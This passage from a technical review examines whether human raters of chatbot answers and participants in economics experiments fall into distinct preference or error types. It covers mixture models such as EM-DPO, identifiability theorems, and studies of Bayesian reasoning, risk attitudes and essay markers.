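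Demographic information would help a developer little in guessing the offset of a person with no earlier ratings. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was still linked to the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in estimated offsets. Some of that variation is sampling error, which gender could not explain, but every rater in the analysis had at least six ratings, and correcting for the error would raise the figure only to about 3%. Two people of the same age, gender and background can therefore use the scale very differently.

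## Can raters be sorted into types from comparisons alone?

Unlike BA-DPO, a mixture of Bradley-Terry models doesn't need the developer to specify an attribute in advance. It groups raters who vote alike and gives each group its own scores for the answers. Votes between two answers can reveal such groups if the data link several votes to each rater, but fitting the model can still fail in practice. The votes also don't show whether any group is mistaken.

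### How votes determine membership

Suppose there are K types. Type k makes up a share ηₖ of all raters and scores answers with its own reward function rₖ. If rater i chose answer Wⱼ over answer Lⱼ in comparison j, the probability of all that rater's votes is

P(votes of rater i) = Σₖ ηₖ ∏ⱼ σ(rₖ(Wⱼ) − rₖ(Lⱼ)).

The product runs over one rater's votes, so the model assumes that each rater stays the same type throughout. The probability that rater i belongs to type k is that type's term in the sum divided by the whole sum.

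For example, suppose 60% of raters belong to a type that likes detail and 40% to a type that likes brevity. A new rater votes three times:

| Vote | Chosen answer's lead, detail type | Probability of the vote | Chosen answer's lead, brevity type | Probability of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the long answer | +1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| For the long answer | +2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| For the short answer | −1 | 27% | +1 | 73% |
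| All three votes | | 17.3% | | 9.8% |

The rater belongs to the detail type with probability 0.6 × 0.173 / (0.6 × 0.173 + 0.4 × 0.098) = 73%. The first and third votes cancel, so only the second raises the estimate from its initial 60%.

This calculation assumes the scores and shares are known. In practice the analyst has to estimate them from the same votes, usually with expectation-maximization, the method that Dawid and Skene used to estimate confusion matrices.

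### Training a language model for each type

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combined this approach with DPO. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, represents each type by a separate copy of the language model, which scores answers as in ordinary DPO. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Make K copies of the starting model and give every type a share of 1/K.
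2. Calculate each rater's probability of belonging to each type from how well each copy predicts that rater's votes.
3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities across raters.
4. Train every copy with DPO on all the votes, weighting each rater's votes by the probability that the rater belongs to that copy's type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The rater in the example would count 73% toward training the detail copy and 27% toward the brevity copy. If the copies were identical, they would predict every vote equally well, so the algorithm needs a way to make them differ. Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough grouping made with k-means, a standard clustering method, and warn that the result is sensitive to this starting point.

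The analyst also has to choose K, the number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several values in two simulations and picked four for both, because higher values did little to increase the trained models' average score gaps between chosen and rejected answers. One simulation contained four groups, but the other contained only three. They also used validation data from each of the true groups to make this choice, which a developer looking for unknown types would not have.

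### Two populations with identical votes

If each rater votes only once, comparisons between two answers can leave the types undetermined, no matter how many raters take part. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. The votes on every pair of answers then split evenly, whether the tastes are strong, weak or absent.

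The table shows three such populations. The raters in each choose between a long, a medium and a short answer that differ only in length. In the second population, half the raters add one point for each step up in length and half subtract one. In the third, half add two points per step and half subtract two.

| | Everyone indifferent | Opposed tastes, one point | Opposed tastes, two points |
|---|---|---|---|
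| Votes for the longer answer in any pair | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the long answer out of three | 33.3% | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| Choose the medium answer out of three | 33.3% | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Choose the short answer out of three | 33.3% | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| One rater votes the same way twice on long against medium | 50% | 61% | 79% |

The first row is the same for all three populations, so one two-way vote per rater can't distinguish them. Having each rater name a favourite out of three answers can, even without a full ranking, because raters with strong opposed tastes rarely pick the medium one.

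The general result is a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to chatbot training. It says that one choice per rater determines the whole distribution of tastes in the population under these conditions:

- The number of raters is unlimited, and each chooses from at least three answers.
- A rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as relevance and style, and only the weights differ between raters.
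- The distribution of weights does not have very heavy tails.
- The features vary enough in every direction, including by very small amounts.
- A rater's weights are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see.

The last condition could fail if raters write their own prompts, because people who like brevity may ask different questions from other raters. The second condition is a strong simplification for a neural-network reward model, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward functions to future work.

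### What linked votes add

The last row of the table shows that two votes from the same rater, without a third answer, also distinguish the three populations. The developer needs more than one piece of information about each person, which can come from a three-way choice or a second two-way vote.

A short calculation shows why. Let w be a rater's weight on length and g a small difference in length between two answers. The probability of a vote for the longer answer is

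σ(wg) = 1/2 + wg/4 − (wg)³/48 + …

Only odd powers of w appear after the constant, so one vote per rater gives the population averages of w, w³ and so on, but not the average of w², which measures how strong people's tastes are in either direction. If the same rater also judges a pair with a difference of h, the probability that both votes go to the longer answer includes the term w²gh/16, and later terms supply the other even powers. Two linked votes per rater on sufficiently varied pairs would therefore also determine the distribution, under the theorem's remaining conditions.

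Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights can be worked out from that person's choices between two options, given enough varied pairs. This takes at least as many pairs as there are features, and their proof assumes that the exact probability of each choice is known, which cannot be determined from a single answer to each pair. Estimating each person's weights separately is harder than estimating how those weights vary across a population.

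Two-way votes may therefore still reveal types when each rater casts many of them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, state that rankings of three or more answers are necessary whenever raters differ, but they omit the condition that each rater votes only once. MultiPref links many votes to each rater, so the impossibility result does not apply to it. Most public preference datasets cannot be used this way because they do not identify the rater behind each vote. MultiPref is one of the few that do, according to Ferrara and colleagues.

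*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a related result without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. An even split in anonymous votes could mean that everyone chooses at random, that half the raters always favour one answer and half always favour the other, or that nobody has a preference and the form forces them to pick. The paper measures lasting disagreement by comparing how often two raters disagree to how often one rater contradicts their own earlier vote. In the population with one-point tastes, the figures are 50% and 39%. If everyone were indifferent, both would be 50%.

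An option to abstain would show how many people have no preference, so a developer needs both repeated votes and abstentions to separate all three explanations. The theorem assumes that a rater's two votes are independent once their type is fixed. If raters remembered their first answers and repeated them, disagreement would look more lasting than it is.

### Tests on simulated people

Chidambaram and colleagues tested how useful three-way choices are by simulating people who each had one of three personalities. Each person made a single choice, picking the phrase that suited them best, such as "act wild and crazy". The first two personalities had exactly opposite tastes and each made up 30% of the population. The table shows how often the trained models predicted new choices correctly.

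| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with each person's type known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| K-means and then DPO, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| DPO with one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results still fell well short of training with known types. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra information in each choice. For each personality, the researchers used whichever trained model fitted it best, so these figures assume that someone can match each person with the right model.

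Their second simulation used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The training data came from 1,500 simulated people who each made 32 two-way choices, so many votes were linked to each person. Average accuracy across the four countries was 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for a single model and 74.0% for separate models trained with the countries known, so there was little to gain from finding the groups. EM-DPO produced larger score gaps than the models trained with known countries, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign that it found further structure within countries. But larger gaps without higher accuracy could also mean that EM-DPO's models were just more confident.

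These scores measure the trained models' predictions, not whether the algorithm grouped people correctly. Ferrara and colleagues checked the groups directly by running EM-DPO with three types on the 60 simulated raters from their tests of BA-DPO. It assigned 54 to 58 of them to one type, although each planted class had only 20.

A shortage of linked votes can't explain this failure, because each rater cast hundreds. The votes also contained the necessary information, since BA-DPO's estimates ranked the raters by bias in nearly the right order. The classes did overlap enough, given their averages and the variation within them, that even an analyst who knew every rater's exact bias toward black-coded names would put about a quarter of the raters in the wrong class. But the analyst would still end up with three sizeable groups.

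The fitting procedure is a more likely cause, though the test does not show which part of it failed. Ferrara and colleagues were comparing EM-DPO with their own method, and they wrote their own version of EM-DPO because no public implementation suited their data and single-processor setup. They ran it only on the smaller language model, with four rounds of sorting before the final training. Another implementation or starting point might have recovered the classes. The result does show that the algorithm can fail to find the types even when the votes contain enough information to identify them.

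Other mixture methods include a safeguard against this kind of collapse. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models for simulated robots and adds a training term that balances how much the method uses each one. Such a term can mislead an analyst who wants to count types, because it favours several active components even when one would describe the data well enough.

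### A mixture that does not know who voted

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train a mixture on data that do not identify raters. They let the weight of each type depend on the prompt x:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ wₖ(x) σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)).

The model assigns a type to each vote instead of each person. If the three votes in the earlier example had no name attached, it would have treated them as votes from three people, with probabilities of 80%, 73% and 36% of belonging to the detail type. It can learn that one preference pattern is common for coding questions and another for poems, but not that a particular rater always votes for the longer response.

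The case for a mixture rests on a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when the population contains different groups. The theorem measures error by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the vote that occurred. Suppose half the raters choose answer A over B 88% of the time and the other half choose it 12% of the time. The best single prediction is 50%, with a log loss of 0.69. Someone who knew each rater's group would have a loss of only 0.37. Shen and colleagues' lower bound for this difference is

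2 × (smallest group's share) × K × (variance of the groups' probabilities) = 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.145 = 0.29,

and the actual difference is 0.33.

The argument uses a variance calculated from each group's average probability over pairs of answers that the chatbot writes independently. If the order within each pair is arbitrary, this average is 50% for every group, so the bound is zero. The argument works if the variance is instead calculated separately for each pair, as in this example.

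A mixture does not remove this error on its own. When the rater's group is unknown, the mixture predicts 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 12% = 50%, the same as the single model. A better prediction requires information about the rater, such as their other votes.

A mixture of rater types can still fit anonymous votes better than a single Bradley-Terry model when the same answers appear in several pairs. Suppose half the raters put A three points above B and B three points above C, while the other half are indifferent among all three. A then beats B in 73% of votes, B beats C in 73%, and A beats C in 75%. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two figures would predict 88% for the third.

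Shen and colleagues supply the missing information in a second stage. They give the model context, such as a user's instructions or past behaviour, and a small number of votes, then raise the weight of the reward functions that predict those votes well. In its simplest form, this reweighting is the membership calculation for a single vote. They then train a small network to choose the weights from the context. They report that the complete method performed as well as methods trained with full supervision.

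Those results provide little evidence about types of people, because the hidden groups in much of the training data are criteria. In HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, people had rated answers on several criteria. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each criterion into separate votes, removed pairs on which all the criteria agreed, and mixed the rest. One person's ratings could therefore supply votes to every group.

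### Learning a profile for each rater

Another approach gives each rater an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes how they vote, and groups raters with similar embeddings. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, learned the embeddings and a reward model together from raters' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They split 21 raters into two groups by embedding and trained a separate reward model for each group.

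The two models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out votes, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on all raters. All three figures are close to the 50% expected by chance. The single model's figure also isn't broken down by group, so the comparison doesn't show how much either group gained from its own model. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.

The embeddings provide little evidence of real groups either. With eight numbers per rater, the highest similarity Shashidhar and colleagues list is 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 raters form 210 pairs, and random embeddings would produce about one pair above 0.80 on average. With 16 numbers per rater, the similarities they list were weaker and involved different pairs.

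When people are grouped after their individual profiles are estimated, errors in the profiles carry over into the groups. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) avoids separate profiles by alternating between assigning people to groups and improving each group's reward model with all its members' votes. In a test with 30 users, 50 pieces of feedback from each and known true preferences, its method, PREC, produced more clearly separated groups than methods that first estimated each person's preferences. EM-DPO also pools votes this way, so pooling alone does not prevent a failure like the one Ferrara and colleagues observed.

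### Why a type of preference is not yet an error type

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models drops Dawid and Skene's assumption that all raters judge the same true labels. Each type of rater has its own scores, with no shared scores from which a type could deviate.

Consider a pair in which the detail type puts the long answer one point ahead and the brevity type puts it one point behind. These votes fit at least four accounts:

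| What is true | Detail type | Brevity type |
|---|---|---|
| The long answer is better by one point | Correct | Biased toward brevity |
| The short answer is better by one point | Biased toward length | Correct |
| The answers are equally good | Biased toward length | Biased toward brevity |
| The best length depends on the reader | Correct about their own needs | Correct about their own needs |

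Every account predicts the same votes from every rater, however many votes are collected, so three-way choices and repeated votes cannot show which account is right. Those data can show that the two types exist, and the test by Saravanan and colleagues can show that the disagreement lasts. However, Saravanan and colleagues explicitly do not treat lasting disagreement as meaningful in itself.

A type's scores may not show whether its members are mistaken. If one type's scores are exactly the reverse of another's, its members may have misread the instructions and clicked the worse answer each time, or the two types may have opposite preferences. The two opposed personalities in Chidambaram and colleagues' simulation had reversed scores, and neither was mistaken. Similarly, a type that gives every answer the same score could consist of people clicking at random or of careful people who see no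 difference. A bias that all raters share does not separate one type from another.

A developer therefore has to decide how to use the types on grounds other than the votes. EM-DPO treats the types as preferences to satisfy. After finding them, Chidambaram and colleagues train one final model to keep the largest regret low, where a type's regret is the reward it loses because the model was not trained for that type alone. In the opinion data, this reduced the largest regret among the inferred types from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73. That aim is reasonable if the types are groups of people with different values, but if one type consists of people who miss factual errors, the same procedure tries to satisfy their preference for wrong answers.

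In a test by Ferrara and colleagues, EM-DPO followed by a similar regret rule reduced the smaller model's probability of black-coded names from 99% under ordinary DPO to 70%. They attribute the reduction to averaging across the type models, one of which had the opposite bias. For women's names, which all three planted classes favoured, the probability was 92%, within the range of variation of DPO's 96%.

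A developer needs some independently checked answers to call a type of rater mistaken, as with confusion matrices. If raters of one type usually prefer the wrong answer when it is longer, the developer has evidence of an error type, at least for factual questions. The question about necklaces can't be checked this way.

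## Do people fall into distinct and interpretable types?

Experimental economists can identify mistakes more confidently than chatbot developers can, because they often set problems with a known best answer. Since the 1990s they have used mixture models to sort people by the decision rule that best explains their choices, and usually report two or three types.

A study that reports distinct types of people can make three separate claims. The first is that the model is nearly certain which type each person belongs to. The second is that the types predict new choices better than a model in which people differ only by degree. The third is that independent evidence, such as people's own accounts of their strategy, supports the label the researchers gave a type. The first claim is the easiest to establish, but it is the weakest evidence that the types are real.

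### Three ways of weighing evidence

El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, tested 257 students at four Californian colleges. A hidden draw selected one of two bingo cages, and the students knew cage A's chance of selection, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The experimenters drew six balls from the selected cage, putting each one back after drawing it, and the students said which cage they thought the balls came from. Each student made 14 to 21 such choices and did not learn during the session which ones were right.

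Bayes's rule combines the prior, which is the cage's chance of selection, with the evidence from the balls. Suppose cage A had a 1/3 chance and four of the six balls are Ns. That result is 1.4 times as probable with cage A as with cage B, but cage B was twice as likely to begin with. The chance that the balls came from cage A is 41%, so B is the better guess. Someone who ignores the prior will choose A, because four Ns look like the contents of cage A. Psychologists call this error representativeness. The opposite error, conservatism, is giving the prior too much weight.

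El-Gamal and Grether described each person's rule by how many Ns the person needed to see before choosing A under each of the three priors. Each prior had eight possible cutoffs, so there are 512 possible rules. In their model, each person follows one rule but sometimes guesses at random. They searched for the set of rules that fit best and assigned each person the rule that explained most of their choices.

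| Rule | Ns needed when A's chance is 1/3 | When it is 1/2 | When it is 2/3 | People, if the method allows two rules | People, if it allows three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 5 | 4 | 3 | 162 | 120 |
| Representativeness | 4 | 4 | 4 | 95 | 93 |
| Conservatism | 6 | 4 | 2 | none | 44 |

The rules the method picked all have a clear meaning, which is notable because it could have picked any of 512. But each person's assignment depends on few choices. Bayes's rule and representativeness differ in only two situations: four Ns when A's chance is 1/3, and three Ns when it is 2/3. These situations made up 1,025 of the 4,520 choices, or about four per person. Bayes's rule and conservatism differ on fewer than two choices per person. In a simulation with a similar number of choices, the method assigned the wrong rule to about 15% of the simulated people who used Bayes's rule.

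The shares also depended on how the students were paid. With two rules allowed, Bayes's rule best described 68% of those who could earn a bonus for a correct answer and 58% of those who received a flat fee.

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed these choices along with data from three smaller experiments. They measured efficiency, which is a person's chance of picking the right cage as a percentage of the best possible chance. People averaged more than 96%, but efficiency differs little between the types. If the three priors are equally common, someone who always ignores the prior has an efficiency of about 96%, and someone who follows the conservative rule about 98%, because the rules lead to different choices only when the two cages are almost equally likely. Mu and colleagues still found considerable differences between people, and their most efficient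 type came close to Bayes's rule.

They also gave the problems to several OpenAI language models, the newest from 2024. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, and in one experiment its efficiency was 12.1% lower than people's. GPT-4 generally used Bayes's rule but made algebraic errors, so it performed about as well as people. GPT-4o did slightly better than people, and o1's efficiency was close to 100%. The models' answers also became more uniform across these versions, so an error type found in one language model may not appear in the next.

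### Choosing the number of types

Allowing another type never makes the fit worse, so researchers need a reason to stop. One approach is penalized likelihood, which subtracts a charge for complexity from the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data). Akaike's criterion charges one point for each parameter. Schwarz's charges half the logarithm of the sample size for each. For k rules and n people, El-Gamal and Grether charge

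3k ln 8 + k ln 2 + n ln k.

The first term penalises choosing three cutoffs per rule, the second favours fewer rules, and the last penalises choosing which rule each person uses. The table gives the scores for all 257 students, along with the log-likelihoods, calculated by adding the penalty back.

| Number of rules | Log-likelihood | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2,198.0 | 6.9 | −2,205.0 |
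| 2 | −1,916.9 | 192.0 | −2,108.9 |
| 3 | −1,818.8 | 303.1 | −2,121.9 |
| 4 | −1,776.0 | 384.0 | −2,160.0 |

Two rules give the best score, although later writers often cite the study as evidence of three types. Adding a third rule improves the log-likelihood by 98.1 but increases the penalty by 111.1, of which 104.2 is for sorting people among the rules. Without that part of the penalty, a third rule and then a fourth would have improved the score. Some penalty for sorting is justified because choosing the best rule for each person after seeing their choices always improves the fit, but the finding of two types depends on how large that penalty is.

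Classification entropy measures how ambiguous the assignments are. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i belongs to type j, then

entropy = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ logₖ pᵢⱼ.

The result is 0 if every assignment is certain and 1 if every type is equally probable for everyone. El-Gamal and Grether report 0.34 with two rules and 0.35 with three, so entropy gives little reason to prefer two rules or three. Because the result is an average, very different populations can have the same value. An entropy of 0.34 with two rules could mean that each person belongs to one of the types with probability 94%, or that a third of people are equally likely to belong to either type and the rest are assigned with certainty.

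Researchers can also fit the model to some choices and test how well it predicts others. Extra types that only describe noise will make those predictions worse. Researchers could use any of these methods to compare a mixture with a continuous model, but they mostly compare mixtures with one another. Those comparisons show how many types describe people best, but they assume that types exist.

### Why a smooth spread of people produces clusters

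The bingo-cage experiment could have produced the same three groups if people differed only by degree. Suppose each person multiplies the prior by a personal weight w:

log-odds of cage A = w × ln(prior odds) + ln(evidence ratio).

Here the evidence ratio is how many times more probable the balls are with cage A than with cage B. A person with w = 1 follows Bayes's rule, and one with w = 0 ignores the prior. With these cages and six balls, people with w between 0 and about 0.5 make exactly the choices that representativeness predicts. The choices of those between 0.5 and 1.5 match Bayes's rule, and the choices of those between 1.5 and 2.5 match conservatism.

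If w followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.63, then 34% of people would fall below 0.5, 54% between 0.5 and 1.5, and 12% above 1.5. El-Gamal and Grether estimated the same shares when they fitted three rules with expectation-maximization. Some bell curve will reproduce any three shares, so the match is not evidence that w follows one. But the experiment cannot rule out a bell curve, because people with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 make identical choices apart from random guesses. El-Gamal and Grether acknowledge that some people who follow the cutoffs for Bayes's rule may be mildly conservative.

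Measuring raters more precisely doesn't stop a mixture model from dividing them into types that don't exist. Suppose raters' leanings toward long answers, θ, are spread evenly from 0 to 2. With about 80 votes per rater on pairs that differ in length, as in MultiPref, a two-type mixture model will place the types near 0.5 and 1.5 and assign about 87% of raters to one of them with a probability of at least 90%. With only ten votes per rater, it will assign about 30% of raters with that much confidence.

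The population is the same in both cases, so clean assignment mainly reflects how much data the analyst has about each person. The mixture would also put raters with leanings of 0.95 and 1.05 in different types, while putting the rater at 0.95 in the same type as one at 0.05. As the data grew, a penalized score would become best for three types and then for four, much as the bird raters split into 11 groups.

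### Near-rational, fatalist and confused players

A mixture can also reveal rules that nobody listed in advance. In *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem* (a 2002 working paper, published in 2004), Houser, Keane and McCabe had 139 people at the University of Arizona play a 15-round game. In each round the players saw what two options would pay and chose one. Option 2 usually paid more at first, but after a player had chosen option 1 six times, each of the next four choices of it earned a 75-cent bonus. Switching from option 2 back to option 1 cost 50 cents. Players would need a computer to find the best strategy.

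The researchers assumed that players add some future value to the immediate payoff of each option. They let that value depend flexibly on how often the player had already chosen each option, with a different formula for each type. They then compared models with one to four types by marginal likelihood, the same measure that Venanzi and colleagues used to choose the number of groups of crowd workers. The model with three types scored clearly higher than the others, even after the researchers changed their prior assumptions.

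| Type | Share of players | Average loss compared with the best strategy | Average number of practice games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-rational | 37% | 2.3% | 58 |
| Fatalist | about 40% | 11.7% | 69 |
| Confused | about 25% | 18.6% | 75 |

In the first round, the best strategy is to take option 1 unless option 2 pays at least 37 cents more, and the estimated rule for each of the three types is close to this. The types differ in later rounds. A player who has taken option 2 in each of the first four rounds is running out of time to earn the bonus, and should now demand about 60 cents extra to take option 2 again. Fatalists demand less than before, as if the bonus were a matter of luck. Confused players lower their demand too soon after choosing option 1 a few times, and by the ninth round they largely ignore option 1's future value. Their choices are also the noisiest.

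The model assigned 86.3% of players to a type with a probability of at least 90%. But in simulated data from the three-type model, near-rational players received an average probability of only 70% for their own type, so the confident assignments of real players may be less reliable than they look. The researchers also showed that their method could find the right number of types in simulated populations with three and five types. They ran this check because a 1984 study by James Heckman and Burton Singer had found that a model with hidden types can fit overall behaviour well while describing the types badly. But both simulated populations consisted of distinct types, so the check doesn't show what the method would do if people varied along a continuum.

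Two of the labels have independent support. About a third of the players answered questions about their strategy afterwards. Near-rational players tended to describe sensible plans, such as taking option 1 unless option 2 paid a lot. Confused players more often misunderstood the game, and one said the aim was to choose option 1 at least nine times in a row. The confused players had also practised the most, so lack of effort does not explain their poor results. The fatalist label has weaker support because it is the researchers' interpretation of an estimated formula. Of the 19 players who were hard to classify with the model, 15 fell between the near-rational and fatalist types.

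Players of every type made the same mistake. Once the bonus began, a player with rounds to spare could sometimes gain by taking option 2 and saving a bonus for later, but no player ever did. A shared mistake cannot separate people into types, and the researchers noticed this one only because they could compare each type's rule with the best strategy.

### Types of attitude to risk

Prospect theory holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, fitted a mixture model to choices about gambles with real money in two experiments in Switzerland and one in China. In all three, about 80% of people distorted probabilities this way and about 20% treated them almost at face value. The model assigned people to one type or the other with probabilities close to 1.

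The same split in three samples suggests that the result is robust, but it could still be a cut through a continuum. In their *Supplement to "Risk and Rationality"* (2010), the researchers pooled all 448 people and fitted three types, separately for men and women. Their formula for the weight that a person gives to a probability p is

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ],

which equals p when γ and δ are both 1. The table applies their estimates to a 10% chance of winning.

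| | Share of men | Weight on a 10% chance | Share of women | Weight on a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linear type | 18% | 10% | 24% | 14% |
| First distorting type | 33% | 34% | 37% | 36% |
| Second distorting type | 49% | 25% | 39% | 27% |

Among men, the two distorting types seem to differ mainly in degree. The near-linear women also overweight the small chance somewhat. Some estimates are imprecise, so they don't establish a continuum, but they don't show a sharp boundary within the 80% either.

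A type's label also depends on which theories the researchers include. A second paper with the main title *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) added salience theory, which holds that people focus on outcomes where the two options' payoffs differ most. The researchers tested 283 people in Lausanne with versions of the Allais paradox. In one version, most people prefer a guaranteed 2,400 points to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If the experimenter removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, many people switch to preferring a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400.

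Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out the switch because the change is the same for both options. Prospect theory explains it by the extra weight people give to the 1% chance of nothing. Salience theory also predicts it, but only when separate rolls of the dice decide the two lotteries. If one roll decides both, the outcomes that stand out are the same before and after the change. The researchers presented the lotteries both ways and found that prospect theory best described 38% of people, salience theory 34% and expected utility theory 28%. Nearly everyone could be clearly assigned to one of the three theories.

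When the researchers left out the salience type, the split between the other two types resembled that in earlier studies. Some of the 80% in the 2010 study might therefore have counted as salience types if the model had included that type. The expected utility label is doubtful for another reason. The theory predicted only 64.1% of that group's choices, hardly more than the 61.0% predicted by simply comparing average payoffs. The other theories predicted 75.9% and 83.0% of their own groups' choices. Some people in the expected utility group may just have chosen erratically.

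The 2021 study tests predictions more extensively than the others. Participants made six extra choices between a safer and a riskier lottery and later put a price on each lottery separately. A person who chooses the safer lottery but puts a higher price on the riskier one has reversed their preference. Of the three theories, only salience theory predicts such reversals. After subtracting reversals in the opposite direction, the rate was 43.3% for salience types, 32.6% for expected utility types and 25.8% for prospect theory types. Salience types had the highest rate, which supports their label, but the other two groups reversed their preferences far more often than their theories predict.

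The researchers then compared two ways of predicting each person's reversals. Predictions from the person's type explained only 5.4% of the variation between people, and predictions from parameters fitted to each person separately explained only 2.5%. The researchers conclude that most of the variation within types is noise. But fitting each person separately is the weakest form of continuous model, and partial pooling did better in Raj's tests on chatbot ratings. Giving everyone in a type the same parameters also pools data strongly, so the types may have predicted better because of the pooling and not because people fall into three kinds.

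The types seemed to predict group averages much better, explaining 93.6% of the variation. But that figure comes from only three averages, and the model predicted too few reversals for every type, by about 27 percentage points. The types were also unrelated to people's scores on personality and reasoning tests and to how long they took to decide.

### Many biases in the same person

A person who follows one rule in a laboratory game may have many different biases outside it. In *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2020) tested 845 members of an American survey panel for 17 biases, including overconfidence, loss aversion and the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely). The median person had ten, and about one in twenty had six or fewer.

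The number of biases per person had a standard deviation of about two, which is roughly what we would expect if each person had an independent 59% chance of showing each bias. These totals show little sign of one group of people who are mostly rational and another who are biased about everything.

Biases tended to occur together, but only weakly. After the researchers corrected for measurement error, the average correlation between two biases was 0.13, rising to 0.25 for biases that theory links. A correlation of 0.25 means one bias accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. If people belonged to a few types, each with its own set of strong biases, the biases within a set would be more strongly correlated. Education was also a poor guide to people's biases, which varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated.

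Stango and Zinman summarized these patterns with factor analysis, which places each person on several continuous scales. In 2020 they reduced 29 measures of biases, preferences, skills and personality to eight factors. The published version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (2023), reduces 20 measures of biases and preferences to four, which concern beliefs, decision quality, patience, and attitudes to risk and uncertainty. So the number of factors, like the number of types, depends on the researchers' choices. Factor analysis assumes continuous scales just as a mixture model assumes types, so finding factors does not show that types are absent. The weak correlations are better evidence against a single typology of people.

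These results are compatible with distinct types within one task. The confused players in Arizona had misunderstood a particular game, and the study gives no evidence that they were confused about probability or overconfident about their abilities. A rater of chatbot answers who favours long ones may or may not also favour flattering ones. A model that gives each rater a separate strength for each bias can describe every combination, while a mixture model would need a type for each common one.

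### Types of essay marker

Marking essays is the closest parallel to rating chatbot answers, since markers also judge open-ended text against broad criteria. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes studied raters of a test of German as a foreign language. They differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings. Eckes estimated severity with a Rasch model, which treats it as a matter of degree.

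Eckes then asked 64 experienced raters of the same test how important they considered each of nine criteria, such as fluency and grammatical correctness (*Rater Types in Writing Performance Assessments*, 2008). A cluster analysis sorted the raters into six types with different priorities. These types describe what raters said they valued, which may not match how they mark.

*Operational Rater Types in Writing Assessment* (2012) compared stated priorities with scoring for 18 of those raters. Eckes estimated how harshly each rater scored each criterion in real marking, and a second cluster analysis produced four types. Raters tended to be harsher on the criteria they had called important and more lenient on the others. This link supports the interpretation of the scoring patterns, because the raters had stated their priorities separately. It doesn't show that there are four kinds of rater,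 because the same link would appear if priorities varied smoothly. The groups are also small, with fewer than five raters each on average.

### Which studies pass which test

None of these studies tested whether its types predict held-out choices better than a partially pooled model in which people vary continuously.

| Study | Clean assignment | Better prediction than a continuum | Independent support for the labels |
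|---|---|---|---|
| El-Gamal and Grether | Partly | Not tested | Some, since psychologists had already described both errors |
| Houser and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Good for near-rational and confused players, weak for fatalists |
| Bruhin and colleagues (2010) | Yes | Not shown | The split recurs in three samples, which supports the pattern more than the label |
| Bruhin and colleagues (2021) | Yes | Only against separate estimates for each person | Some for salience types, little for expected utility types |
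| Eckes (2008 and 2012) | Not shown | Not tested | Good for the link between priorities and harshness, weak for the number of types |

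## Does a person keep the same error type over time and across tasks?

A developer who finds that a rater favours long answers may want to use that finding to correct the rater's votes next month or on another kind of prompt. This works only if the rater still has the same bias. Economists have tested the same people twice, or given them several tasks, to see whether their biases persist. The results are mixed, partly because a bias can be stable in several ways.

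### Stable shares, ranks and types

Suppose 40 of 100 raters favour long answers in January, and 40 of the same 100 favour them in June. The share is stable, but the 40 could be different people. If raters' bias in June were unrelated to their bias in January, on average 16 of the original 40 would still be biased and 36 of the other 60 would still be unbiased. So 52 of the 100 would stay in the same group by chance.

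Raters can also change type while keeping their rank. Suppose new instructions halve every rater's bias toward longer answers. The most biased rater is still the most biased, but if the analyst defined a type as having a bias above 1, a rater whose bias falls from 1.5 to 0.75 no longer belongs to it.

| What stays the same | What may still change | What a developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The share of raters in each type | Who belongs to which type | A forecast of the average bias in a large group |
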